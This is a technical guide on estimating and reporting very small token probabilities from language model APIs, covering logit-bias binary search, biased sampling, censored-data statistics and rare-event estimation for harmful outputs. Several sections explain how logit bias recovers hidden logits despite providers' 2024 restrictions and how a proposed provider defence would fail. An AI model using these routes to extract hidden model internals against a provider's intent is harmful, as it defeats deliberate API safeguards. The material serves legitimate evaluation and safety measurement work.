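If a token has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the token never appears in n draws, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/n.

Measuring the probability takes more draws than bounding it. The relative standard error is about one over the square root of the number of hits, so an error of 10% requires about 100 hits.

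| Probability | Draws to bound it | Draws to measure it to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 100 trillion |

OpenAI's Chat Completions API allows up to 128 answers per request, according to its reference, so three million draws would take more than 23,000 requests. A smaller sample gives only a weak limit on a log-ratio. In the example from the start, an added paragraph raised a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred. If the token never appeared in 3,000 draws without the paragraph, a user could conclude only that the paragraph had made it at least ten times more likely.

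### Binary search on the most likely token

At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the token with the highest logit. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use this to measure logits through an API that returns only text. They add a bias to one token and find the smallest bias that makes the model write it. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the top token's.

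In the three-token example, "yes" has a logit of 4 and "fish" has −10, so the gap is 14. A user who knows only that it lies between 0 and 100 would find it like this, asking for a single output token each time:

| Query | Bias on "fish" | Output | The gap lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | fish | 0 and 50 |
| 2 | 25 | fish | 0 and 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | yes | 12.5 and 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | fish | 12.5 and 18.75 |
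| 5 | 15.625 | fish | 12.5 and 15.625 |
| … | | | |
| 14 | 13.995 | yes | 13.995 and 14.001 |

Each query halves the range, so 14 queries reduce it from 100 to 0.006. Morris and colleagues' program starts with a small bias and doubles it until the model generates the token, which takes fewer queries when the gap is small.

Recovering the logits of a whole vocabulary takes fewer queries per token if the user biases many tokens at once. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but an output that identifies one token out of many can carry more. With simple binary search, Carlini and colleagues recovered logits to 7.2 bits of precision using ten queries each. Their best method with several biased tokens reached 18 bits using 3.7 queries per logit. This method is faster because tokens share queries, so it helps little when the user wants only one token's logit.

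### From a gap to a probability

A gap compares only two tokens. If g_i is token i's gap from the top token, its probability is

p_i = exp(−g_i) / Σ_j exp(−g_j)

The sum includes every token in the vocabulary, so Morris and colleagues run a separate search for each one. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens and 14 queries per search, this takes 448,000 queries for one prompt.

The top token's own probability makes all the other searches unnecessary, because the sum equals 1/p_top:

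ln p_i = ln p_top − g_i

If the service returns unbiased logprobs, ln p_top is the first value on the list. For "fish", this gives −0.127 − 14 = −14.127. Nazir and colleagues describe this shortcut, but their formula adds the bias instead of subtracting it. For "fish", that would give +13.87, which corresponds to an impossible probability of about a million.

OpenAI's 2024 change therefore made the measurement slower but didn't prevent it on models that accept a logit bias. The measurement now takes one ordinary request and about 14 biased ones, instead of two. Carlini and colleagues suggest that providers could refuse any request that uses both a logit bias and logprobs, but this method would still work because it gets the logprob and the gap from separate requests.

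If the service returns no logprobs, a few ordinary draws at temperature 1 are enough to estimate p_top. If "yes" appears in 88 of 100 draws, ln p_top is −0.13 with a standard error of 0.04. Even a rough count is useful, because a token that appears more than half the time has a logprob between −0.69 and 0.

Counting draws can also check the returned logprobs. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that OpenAI leaves special tokens, such as the one that starts a function call, out of the list and rescales the rest, but gives no measurements. If this is true, and such a token had a probability of 30%, every listed logprob would be 0.36 nats too high.

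### Errors in the search

OpenAI's cap of 100 on the bias matters only for tokens more than 100 nats below the top token, which have probabilities below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Restricting the bias to whole numbers limits precision more seriously. OpenAI's Python reference lists the bias as an integer, while its command-line reference lists it only as a number. If an interface accepts only integers, seven queries narrow the gap to a range one nat wide, and further queries can't narrow it more. The midpoint of that range can be off by up to half a nat, a factor of 1.6 in probability.

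When a bias exactly closes the gap between two tokens, they tie, and the software's tie-breaking rule decides which one wins. With integer biases, "fish" ties with "yes" at 14. If the rule picks "yes", "fish" first wins at 15, and the midpoint estimate of 14.5 is off by half a nat, the maximum error. With fine biases, ties have a negligible effect. However, if the logits are on a bf16 grid with steps of 0.125, a search to 0.006 measures the gap between the rounded logits, so the rounding error remains.

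Run-to-run noise can reverse an answer only when the bias is close to the switching point, so it usually shifts the result by about the size of the noise. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) ran two small Pythia models in fp32 with different batch sizes. The logits moved by at most five steps of the fp32 grid. This changed the exact values their search recovered for 15 of 16 inputs, but the changes are far too small to matter for a log-ratio.

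Errors that can happen at any bias are more harmful. Chen and Gong simulated a service that gives the wrong answer to 10% of queries, whatever the bias. Their search needs about 48 answers because it recovers every bit of the logits, and it succeeded in only 17 of 2,520 attempts. Sending each query nine times and taking the majority answer raised the number of successes to 2,411, but used 437 responses per attempt. A 14-query search would have a 23% chance of getting no wrong answers at that error rate.

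A wrong answer early in a search often makes the search end right next to the bias used in that query. If the second query above had wrongly returned "yes" at a bias of 25, every later query would have returned "fish", and the search would have ended just above 25. A result this close to the bias from an early query is therefore suspicious, and repeating that query a few times shows whether the answer was wrong.

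The precision of the addition also matters. In Chen and Gong's tests, vLLM and two other programs for running models, SGLang and llama.cpp, all added the bias in fp32, where the rounding is negligible. A server that added it in bf16 could cause two errors:

- At the switching point, the biased logit is about as large as the top logit. If that is between 16 and 32, rounding the sum can shift the result by 0.06 nats.
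- Rounding the bias itself can add 0.125 nats if it is between 32 and 64. Whole-number biases avoid this error because bf16 represents every integer up to 256 exactly.

### Sampling with a bias

At a temperature of 1, the user can choose a bias that makes the rare token appear in about half of the draws, and then count. Because a bias of b raises the token's log-odds by exactly b, a token that appears in a fraction f of the draws has original log-odds of

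ln(f / (1 − f)) − b

The standard error of f is √(f(1 − f)/n). A small change in f changes ln(f/(1 − f)) by 1/(f(1 − f)) times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is

1 / √(n f (1 − f))

The standard error of the estimated log-odds is smallest when f, the fraction of draws that return the token, is ½. There it equals 2/√n for n draws. With 400 draws, it is 0.10 nats at f = 50%, 0.17 at 10% or 90%, and 0.36 at 2% or 98%, so the bias doesn't have to bring f to exactly ½.

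Suppose a token has a probability of 10⁻¹², or log-odds of −27.63. A few small batches are enough to find a suitable bias:

| Bias | Chance of the token in each draw | Likely hits in 10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | practically 100% | 10 |
| 25 | 7% | 0 or 1 |
| 37 | 99.99% | 10 |
| 31 | 97% | 9 or 10 |
| 28 | 59% | about 6 |

The user then takes 400 draws at a bias of 28. If the token appears 236 times, its log-odds are ln(236/164) − 28 = −27.64. The 95% range is 0.2 nats either way, which puts the probability between 0.82 × 10⁻¹² and 1.2 × 10⁻¹². Sampling without a bias would take 100 trillion draws to reach the same precision.

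Unlike binary search, this method doesn't need the top token's probability, because the log-odds compare the token with all the others together. It also works when biases must be whole numbers. The best integer leaves the biased log-odds within half a nat of zero, so f is between 38% and 62%, and the count gives the fractional part of the log-odds that an integer bias can't.

Even when the token never appears, the bias lowers the upper limit on its probability considerably. If n draws at a bias of b produce no hits, the original probability is below about (3/n)e⁻ᵇ. With a bias of 10, about 140 draws without a hit are enough to put a token's original probability below one in a million, compared with three million draws without the bias.

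A log-ratio combines the errors of two measurements. With 400 draws under each prompt, its standard error is 0.14 nats, which is small compared with a ten-million-fold effect. Detecting a 10% change in probability at twice the standard error takes about 3,500 draws per prompt. At that precision, run-to-run noise also matters. Draws within one request probably come from a single computation of the logits and so share the same noise, which makes it better to spread them over many requests.

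### Checking the assumptions

The formula assumes that the service adds the full bias, samples at a temperature of 1 and doesn't remove any tokens before sampling. Measuring the token at two biases tests the first two assumptions together. The token in the example should appear in 16% of draws at a bias of 26 and 91% at a bias of 30, and ln(f/(1 − f)) should rise by 4. With 400 draws at each bias, the rise has a standard error of 0.22. A rise of about 2 would mean that the temperature is 2 or that the service halves the bias.

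Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, has little effect near f = ½ if the threshold is high. A top-p of 0.95 removes at most 5% of the probability, which raises the log-odds of a token with half of the total by at most 0.11 nats. But a token whose biased probability is above 95% would be the only one left, and every draw would be a hit.

The draws must also be independent. A fixed random seed or a stored response can return the same token every time, in which case 400 draws give no more information than one. Identical batches of answers are a sign of this problem.

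### One query per question

One query per question can be enough to assess a model over many questions. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) measure calibration this way in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. The first version appeared in September 2026 as *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias*.

The model has to answer A or B, where one letter means "true" and the other "false". Let S be the hidden probability of "true" divided by the total probability of the two letters. To find out whether S is at least t, the user adds −ln(t/(1 − t)) to the logit of "true" and sets the temperature to zero. The model then answers "true" exactly when S ≥ t. For t = 0.9, the bias is −2.2, so the model answers "true" only if it was at least nine times as likely as "false" before the bias. Adding another 50 to the logits of both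 letters keeps the model from choosing any other token.

The calibration measure compares random groups of questions with different thresholds, without measuring S for any single question. Suppose that in one group, S is at least 0.6 for 50% of the questions, and for 38% S is at least 0.6 and the statement is true. In another group, S is at least 0.8 for 30%, and for 26% S is at least 0.8 and the statement is true. By subtraction, about 20% of questions have S between 0.6 and 0.8, and about 12% have S in this range and a true statement. So about 60% of the statements in the range are true, compared with a typical predicted probability of 70%, which means the model is overconfident there.

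Plaud and colleagues tested the bias mechanism with 4,000 queries to four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. The output was always A or B and always agreed with the logits. For the main experiments, they simulated the answers from stored logits. At one query per question, their method had the lowest error of those compared in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. Binary search needed about 4–5 queries per question to match it. They didn't test a hosted service, where noise or a faulty bias setting could change the answers.

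Using one query slows convergence. With ten times as many questions, the theoretical limit on the squared error falls by a factor of 2.5, compared with 4.6 when the probabilities are visible.

S compares only two letters, and adding 50 to both obscures how likely they were together, so this test doesn't measure the absolute probability of a rare token. The choice of letter also affects the result. Swapping the meanings of A and B changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 4 for Gemma.

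A similar design could measure a rare token's average gap from the top token over many prompts. If all the gaps lie between 20 and 40 nats, the user can give each prompt one random bias from that range at a temperature of zero. A token with a gap of 28 stays below the top token for 40% of these biases, so the average gap is 20 plus 20 times the fraction of prompts where the token stays below. With 1,000 prompts and an average gap of 28, the standard error is about 0.3 nats. Full searches would cover only 71 prompts with the same number of queries, and the standard error would be 0.6 nats if the gaps had a standard deviation of 5 nats.

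### Which services accept a logit bias

The logit bias setting is widely documented, but there is little evidence that it works on a particular hosted model. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, note that major hosted APIs and programs for running models document the setting, but they ran their experiments on open-weight models.

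| Service or software | Does the bias work? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp | Yes | Chen and Gong's tests, October 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Possibly, with reasoning off | The general reference lists the setting but says support varies by model |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Probably not | Reasoning can't be turned off |
| Anthropic: Claude | No | Not offered as of the 2024 research on logit recovery |

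OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists "low" as the lowest reasoning effort, so even if that model accepted a bias, its hidden reasoning would mean there was no single gap to measure. A 2026 forum thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more of the models that can turn reasoning off now accept temperature and top-p settings. The poster also complains that OpenAI doesn't document which model accepts which setting. A test request would show whether these models also accept a logit bias.

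A request can succeed even if the bias has no effect. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a user gave "blog" a bias of −100 in a classification task and asked for "blog" as the answer. The model still wrote it, and the user reports that the bias had no effect on any model tested. According to a later reply, the bias works in the Chat Completions API only if the request sets neither temperature nor top-p. The thread began with a question about GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may behave differently.

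If that restriction still applies, binary search won't work there because it requires a temperature of zero. Sampling with a bias would still work if the default temperature is 1, which the test with two biases can confirm.

If the service ignores the bias without reporting an error, a token looks much rarer than it may be. In a binary search, every query returns the top token, so the user concludes that the gap is at least 100 and the probability is below 10⁻⁴³. In biased sampling, 400 draws at a bias of 50 that never produce the token seem to put its probability below 10⁻²³. In both cases, the true probability could be one in a thousand.

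The user can rule this out by giving the second most likely token a bias of 100, using exactly the same settings as the planned measurement. The model should then write that token every time. Repeating the check at the end of the session shows whether the service stopped applying the bias partway through.

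## How should a probability below the limit be reported and compared?

When a token is missing from one of two lists, its log-ratio is only a one-sided limit. Suppose a token has a logprob of −3.2 under prompt A but is missing from the top-20 list under prompt B, where the list cut-off is −9.18. Its logprob under B is at most −9.18, so the log-ratio of A to B is at least

−3.2 − (−9.18) = 5.98

The token is at least 395 times as likely under A as under B, with no upper limit on the ratio. For example, if the true logprob under B were −30, the log-ratio would be 26.8.

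Rounding could lower this limit by up to 0.25 if the logits are stored in bf16 and lie between 16 and 32. A cautious report would therefore give the log-ratio as at least 5.73, or a factor of at least 308.

### Filling in a number

Many programs can't handle "at least", so analysts often replace the missing logprob with a number. The table shows the results for this example.

| Replacement for the missing value | Log-ratio | Apparent effect |
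|---|---|---|
| The cut-off, −9.18 | 5.98 | 395 times as likely |
| Half the cut-off's probability, −9.87 | 6.67 | 791 times |
| A probability of 10⁻⁶, or −13.82 | 10.62 | 41,000 times |
| A probability of 10⁻¹⁰, or −23.03 | 19.83 | 408 million times |
| −100 | 96.8 | about 10⁴² times |
| −9999.0 | 9,995.8 | about 10⁴³⁴¹ times |

The model's output is the same in every row, so the size of the "effect" depends only on the analyst's choice. Only the first row has a clear meaning, and only if its value is reported with the words "at least".

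Environmental chemists have the same problem when a pollutant's concentration is too low for their instruments, and they commonly replace the missing value with a fraction of the detection limit. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, argues that this can hide real differences or create false ones, and that it is generally unacceptable. A review of metals in children's hair, *Technology-Related Trace Elements in Paediatric Scalp-Hair Biomonitoring*, warns that the bias is worst when many values are missing or when one group has more missing values than the other. Comparisons between prompts often have unequal numbers of missing values, because a prompt that makes a token more likely also makes it appear in more of the lists the API returns.

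### When the limit doesn't give the sign

If the token is missing from the lists under both prompts, the lists don't show which prompt makes it more likely. Suppose the cut-offs are −9.18 under A and −6.05 under B. The true logprobs under A and B could be −10 and −20, a log-ratio of +10, or −20 and −10, a log-ratio of −10. Filling in the cut-offs would give −3.13, as if the token were 23 times less likely under A, but this number is only the difference between the cut-offs. Filling in −100 for both would give 0, which looks like evidence of no effect.

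The sign of the log-ratio can also be unclear when only one value is missing. If a token has a logprob of −7.5 under A and falls below B's cut-off of −6.05, the log-ratio of A to B is at least −1.45. The token could be up to 4.3 times less likely under A than under B, or more likely by any factor. The proper entry is "undetermined", unless the user can measure the token with a logit bias.

### Summarising many comparisons

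In this invented example, a researcher adds the same paragraph to nine prompts and measures one token each time.

| Prompt | Logprob with the paragraph | Logprob without it | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −4.0 | −5.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | −3.6 | −5.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −1.9 | −4.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.7 | −6.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 | −3.9 | at most −8.0 | at least 4.1 |
| 7 | −3.2 | at most −9.18 | at least 5.98 |
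| 8 | −1.5 | at most −8.0 | at least 6.5 |
| 9 | −2.4 | at most −9.6 | at least 7.2 |

With complete data, the average log-ratio would be a good summary because it gives the typical factor by which the probability changes. *Analyzing lognormal data* (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025) recommends this approach for drug measurements, where effects also tend to multiply. In its simulated example, the effect of a treatment that roughly tripled a measurement was undetectable in the raw numbers (p = 0.22) but clear after taking logarithms (p = 0.015).

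With missing values, the average depends on what replaces them, but the median usually doesn't.

| Treatment of the four missing values | Average log-ratio | Median log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out those prompts | 1.86 | 1.9 |
| Use the cut-off | 3.68 | 3.3 |
| Use a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Use −100 | 44.3 | 3.3 |
| Use −9999.0 | 4,443.8 | 3.3 |

The median is the fifth of the nine values in order. All four incomplete log-ratios are above 3.3, and how far above doesn't affect the median. Only leaving those prompts out changes it, because that removes the largest effects. *Thickness determination of the tidemark of human articular cartilage*, which maps lead in cartilage, uses medians for the same reason. Ignoring the spots with no detectable lead would make the average too high, and counting them as zero might make it too low.

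Calculating a summary twice, once with every missing value at its limit and once with every missing value far beyond it, shows whether the missing values matter. This works for any summary. The missing values don't matter if the two results agree, and the report should give the range if they differ.

Counts can also be reported when some values are missing. The paragraph made the token at least 10 times as likely (a log-ratio of 2.3) for six of the nine prompts, whatever the missing values are. It made the token at least 100 times as likely (4.6) for three or four prompts, depending on the value for prompt 6. All nine log-ratios are positive, which would have a probability of 0.2% if increases and decreases were equally likely.

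Counting how often the token is listed at all is riskier, because a longer list or a lower cut-off raises the count even when the token's probability stays the same. A fair comparison uses one threshold for all the lists, at or above their highest cut-off. If the highest cut-off is −4.92, the researcher can count how often the token's logprob is above −4.9 with and without the paragraph.

### Survival analysis

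When some of the limits fall among the exact values, the median may not be obvious. Suppose five log-ratios are 1, at least 1.5, 2, 3 and at least 4. The median is 2 if the two incomplete values are at their limits and 3 if they are far above them.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, gives a single estimate of the median. Each of the five log-ratios starts with a weight of 20%. The method divides the weight of "at least 1.5" equally among the three higher entries, raising each to 26.7%. The cumulative weight is then 20% at 1, 46.7% at 2 and 73.3% at 3. It first passes 50% at 3, so the estimated median is 3.

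The method doesn't require the distribution to have a particular shape, but it does assume that a value known only to be above 1.5 is distributed like the other values above 1.5. This is doubtful for top-k lists, because their cutoff probability is lowest when the model is nearly certain of one token, which is also when other tokens tend to be especially unlikely. If the assumption fails, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many prompts the researcher adds.

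Kaplan–Meier also needs enough visible values. *Statistical methods for handling nondetected results in food chemical monitoring data* cites a finding that Kaplan–Meier is the best overall method when less than 70% of the data are missing. *Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data* says that it performs poorly when more than 50% are missing or fewer than eight values are visible. The nine prompts above have only five visible log-ratios, so the plain median and counts are better for them. In *Source apportionment of eleven trace metals across six São Paulo river basins*, 97.5% of the arsenic measurements were below the detection limit, and the method could not give a median.

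### Tobit models

A Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, assumes a shape for the whole distribution, usually the bell curve of the normal distribution. Suppose the token's baseline logprobs have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A visible logprob contributes the height of the bell curve at that value. A missing one contributes the probability of falling below its cut-off c:

Φ((c − μ)/σ)

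Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 3, the token should be missing from 61% of lists with a cut-off of −9.18 and from 91% of lists with a cut-off of −6.05. The program searches for the mean and standard deviation that best fit both the visible values and the pattern of missing ones.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, adapt this to paired measurements, such as one person's scores on two tests. They simulated tests with a maximum score, which hides high values just as a list cut-off hides low ones. In one set of simulations, the two tests had the same true average, but scores on the second were 1.5 times as spread out, and 30% of people got the maximum on the first. An ordinary paired t-test, which should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, did so 46% of the time with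 100 people and 99% with 500, because a larger sample reduces the random error in the averages but not the bias. The Tobit versions stayed close to 5%.

That ordinary test treated the maximum as a real score, which is equivalent to filling in the cut-off. The simulation was favourable to the Tobit model, however, because the true scores followed exactly the normal distribution that the model assumes. Real data may not follow it; in *Censored data considerations and analytical approaches for salivary bioscience data*, measurements of a protein in saliva departed somewhat from normality even after a log transformation. With token probabilities, the most important part of the distribution is hidden, so the visible data can't confirm its shape. Anyone who uses a Tobit model should also fit one with a longer lower tail and report how much the answer changes.

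### Average probabilities are easier

The missing values hardly affect the average probability. Without the paragraph, the five visible probabilities in the nine-prompt example add up to 0.1059, and the four missing ones add at most 0.0008. The average probability is therefore between 1.18% and 1.19%, although the average logprob has no lower limit.

The average probability is the right measure for predicting how often the token will appear if people use these nine prompts equally often. It is a poor measure of the paragraph's effect on the prompts where the token was very unlikely, because prompt 1 alone accounts for 78% of the total. Researchers should decide whether they want to predict the token's overall frequency or measure that effect before choosing what to average.

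### What to record

Someone else can judge a small probability only if the report says how it was obtained and what the smallest measurable value was. These details are enough for most purposes:

- the model's exact version, the provider, and the date and time of each request
- the full prompt, the token's number in the vocabulary and its position in the output
- the length of the list, k, and the cut-off at every position where the token was missing
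- whether the logprobs are raw or processed, with the temperature and any bias, penalties or filters
- the number format, if known, or the grid step found in the data
- the number of repeats, their standard deviation and how many of them lacked the token

The data file should have separate columns for the measured value, the cut-off and the status. The status could be "measured", "below cut-off", "recovered with a bias" or "invalid" (for empty lists and failed requests). The value column stays blank unless there is a measurement, so nobody can average a placeholder by accident.

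The written result can still be short, as in this example: "We used raw logprobs from the top 20, with a grid step of 0.125 and ten repeats per prompt. The token's logprob was −3.2 on prompt A. On prompt B, the token was missing from all ten lists, and the average cut-off was −9.18. The log-ratio is at least 5.98, or 5.73 allowing for rounding." Using the average cut-off is valid because the token was below the cut-off in each repeat, so its average logprob is below the average cut-off.

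Dates and cut-offs matter most in long-running studies. The São Paulo river database stored the detection limit for the 86% of mercury measurements that were too low to detect. The stored values show a clear downward trend since 1978, but *Source apportionment of eleven trace metals across six São Paulo river basins* warns that this may reflect a change in detection practice rather than cleaner water. The same could happen with a record of OpenAI logprobs that starts before March 2024, when the maximum number of listed tokens rose from 5 to 20. If the record used the cut-off as the probability of any missing token, a token that was never listed would seem to become less likely that month.

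### Reading the logit directly

With an open-weight model, the user can run the prompt once with an fp32 output layer and read the target token's logit and logprob directly, without a list of top tokens. This takes no more work for a logprob of −40 than for one of −4.

Rounding errors from the earlier layers remain, so the user should rerun a sample of the prompts entirely in fp32 to see how far the logprobs shift. If the shifts are around 0.05 nats, they don't matter for a log-ratio of 6. If they reach 2 nats, the user should report this.

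The result applies only to that copy of the model. A company that hosts the same model may use 8-bit weights or put different hidden text around the user's prompt, and either can change the probability of a rare token. Before relying on the local value, it is worth comparing the probabilities of some tokens that are visible in both the local output and the company's.

### One prompt or many

Even an exact logprob gives a token's probability only after one particular text, which can differ greatly from its average probability across the prompts users send. Suppose users send a million different prompts equally often, and a token has a probability of one half after one of them and 10⁻¹² after each of the others. Its average probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and practically all of that comes from the one prompt, so measuring the 10⁻¹² more precisely would have a negligible effect on the average. A random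 sample of 1,000 of these prompts would have only a 0.1% chance of including that prompt.

Small changes in wording can produce differences this large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, an open model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording to 0.0015 with the worst rewording.

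Those estimates cover whole answers instead of single tokens. Angell and colleagues made them using importance sampling. They altered the target model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for how much more likely the alteration had made each answer. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain answer, each appearance counts as one thousandth. The method generally matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

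Ordinary sampling can't check the smallest probabilities, though. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which is enough to confirm a probability of 0.001 but not one of 5 × 10⁻¹². They also list a probability of 0.0 for one request to Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for the same request worded differently. The zero means no sampled answer contributed to the estimate, so the log-ratio has no meaningful value.

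*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without altering the model. A program writes many answers at once, pausing at intervals to copy promising beginnings, those that seem to be heading towards the behaviour, and drop some of the others. Suppose it has 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and 4 look promising. It can replace those 4 with 50 copies weighted 0.0008 each, and the other 96 with 50 weighted 0.0192 each. If 5 of the promising copies end in the behaviour and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.004. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average even if the program is bad at spotting promising beginnings, though it then varies more between runs.

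### Estimating rare outputs over many inputs

Neither method measures how often a behaviour occurs over all the prompts people might send. Wu and Hilton study a simplified version of that problem, in which a program generates random inputs and the model always writes its most likely token. They ask how often the model writes a particular token.

The experiments used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, including Python code and Spanish text. Each combination of model and input had 256 target tokens, with known frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 (2¹⁶) times, far too few to measure such low frequencies by ordinary sampling.

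Two of the methods use importance sampling. They look for inputs that raise the target token's logit, then correct for how rare those inputs are. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final internal vector for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many would produce the target token. QLD can therefore estimate the probability without finding an input that produces the token, but the estimate is valid only if the two parts vary independently. The last method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

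Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which the error measure couldn't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies, which someone estimating an unknown frequency wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this adjustment and added a method called GA-AMLS. It also works on the final internal vectors, but it breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if 10% of vectors bring the target token's logit within some distance of the highest logit, and 10% of those bring it closer still, nine such steps give a probability of 10⁻⁹.

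The best method depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were penalized. When the penalties were about equal, GA-AMLS had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD was best because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

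These results are less certain for the rarest tokens, because the "true" frequencies are themselves estimates. A token with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ should be the top token about four times in 4.3 billion random inputs, so its estimated frequency has a relative standard error of 48%. With tokens weighted equally, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD after Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest cases.

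GA-AMLS, like a Tobit model, has to assume a shape for the unseen part of a distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested this assumption on 12 target tokens with random hexadecimal inputs. The estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one token with their chosen long-tailed distribution, and for 11 tokens with a normal distribution.

Nobody has shown that these methods work on large chat models with realistic prompts. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test queries, an approach that is closer to practical use. Better logprobs would improve the inputs to their forecast, but its accuracy would still depend on how closely the test queries resemble the ones people will send.

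### The same behaviour in other words

A behaviour can be common even when a token that expresses it is rare. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) points out that different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same probability. A model that almost never begins a refusal with "No" may still refuse often, beginning with "Sorry" or "I can't" instead.

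The log-ratio of one token can therefore be large even when the behaviour is the same under both prompts. Suppose the token in the first example is "No", with a probability of 0.041 under prompt A and at most 0.0001 under prompt B. Suppose also that "Sorry" has a probability of 0.259 under A and 0.300 under B, and that both words always begin a refusal. Refusals starting with one of these words then make up about 30% of answers under each prompt. The log-ratio of at least 5.98 for "No" is correct, but it reflects a change of wording.

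To remedy this, Holtzman and colleagues compare each answer's probability with its baseline probability, which is measured in the same kind of task but without the question. This is also a log-ratio, so it has the same problem when the baseline is missing. Jones and colleagues faced a similar choice when they measured how likely a model was to give dangerous instructions. The probability of one fixed sentence can be computed in a single pass through the model, but it may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in some form. Sampling many answers and checking each one comes closer to measuring the behaviour but takes much more computation.
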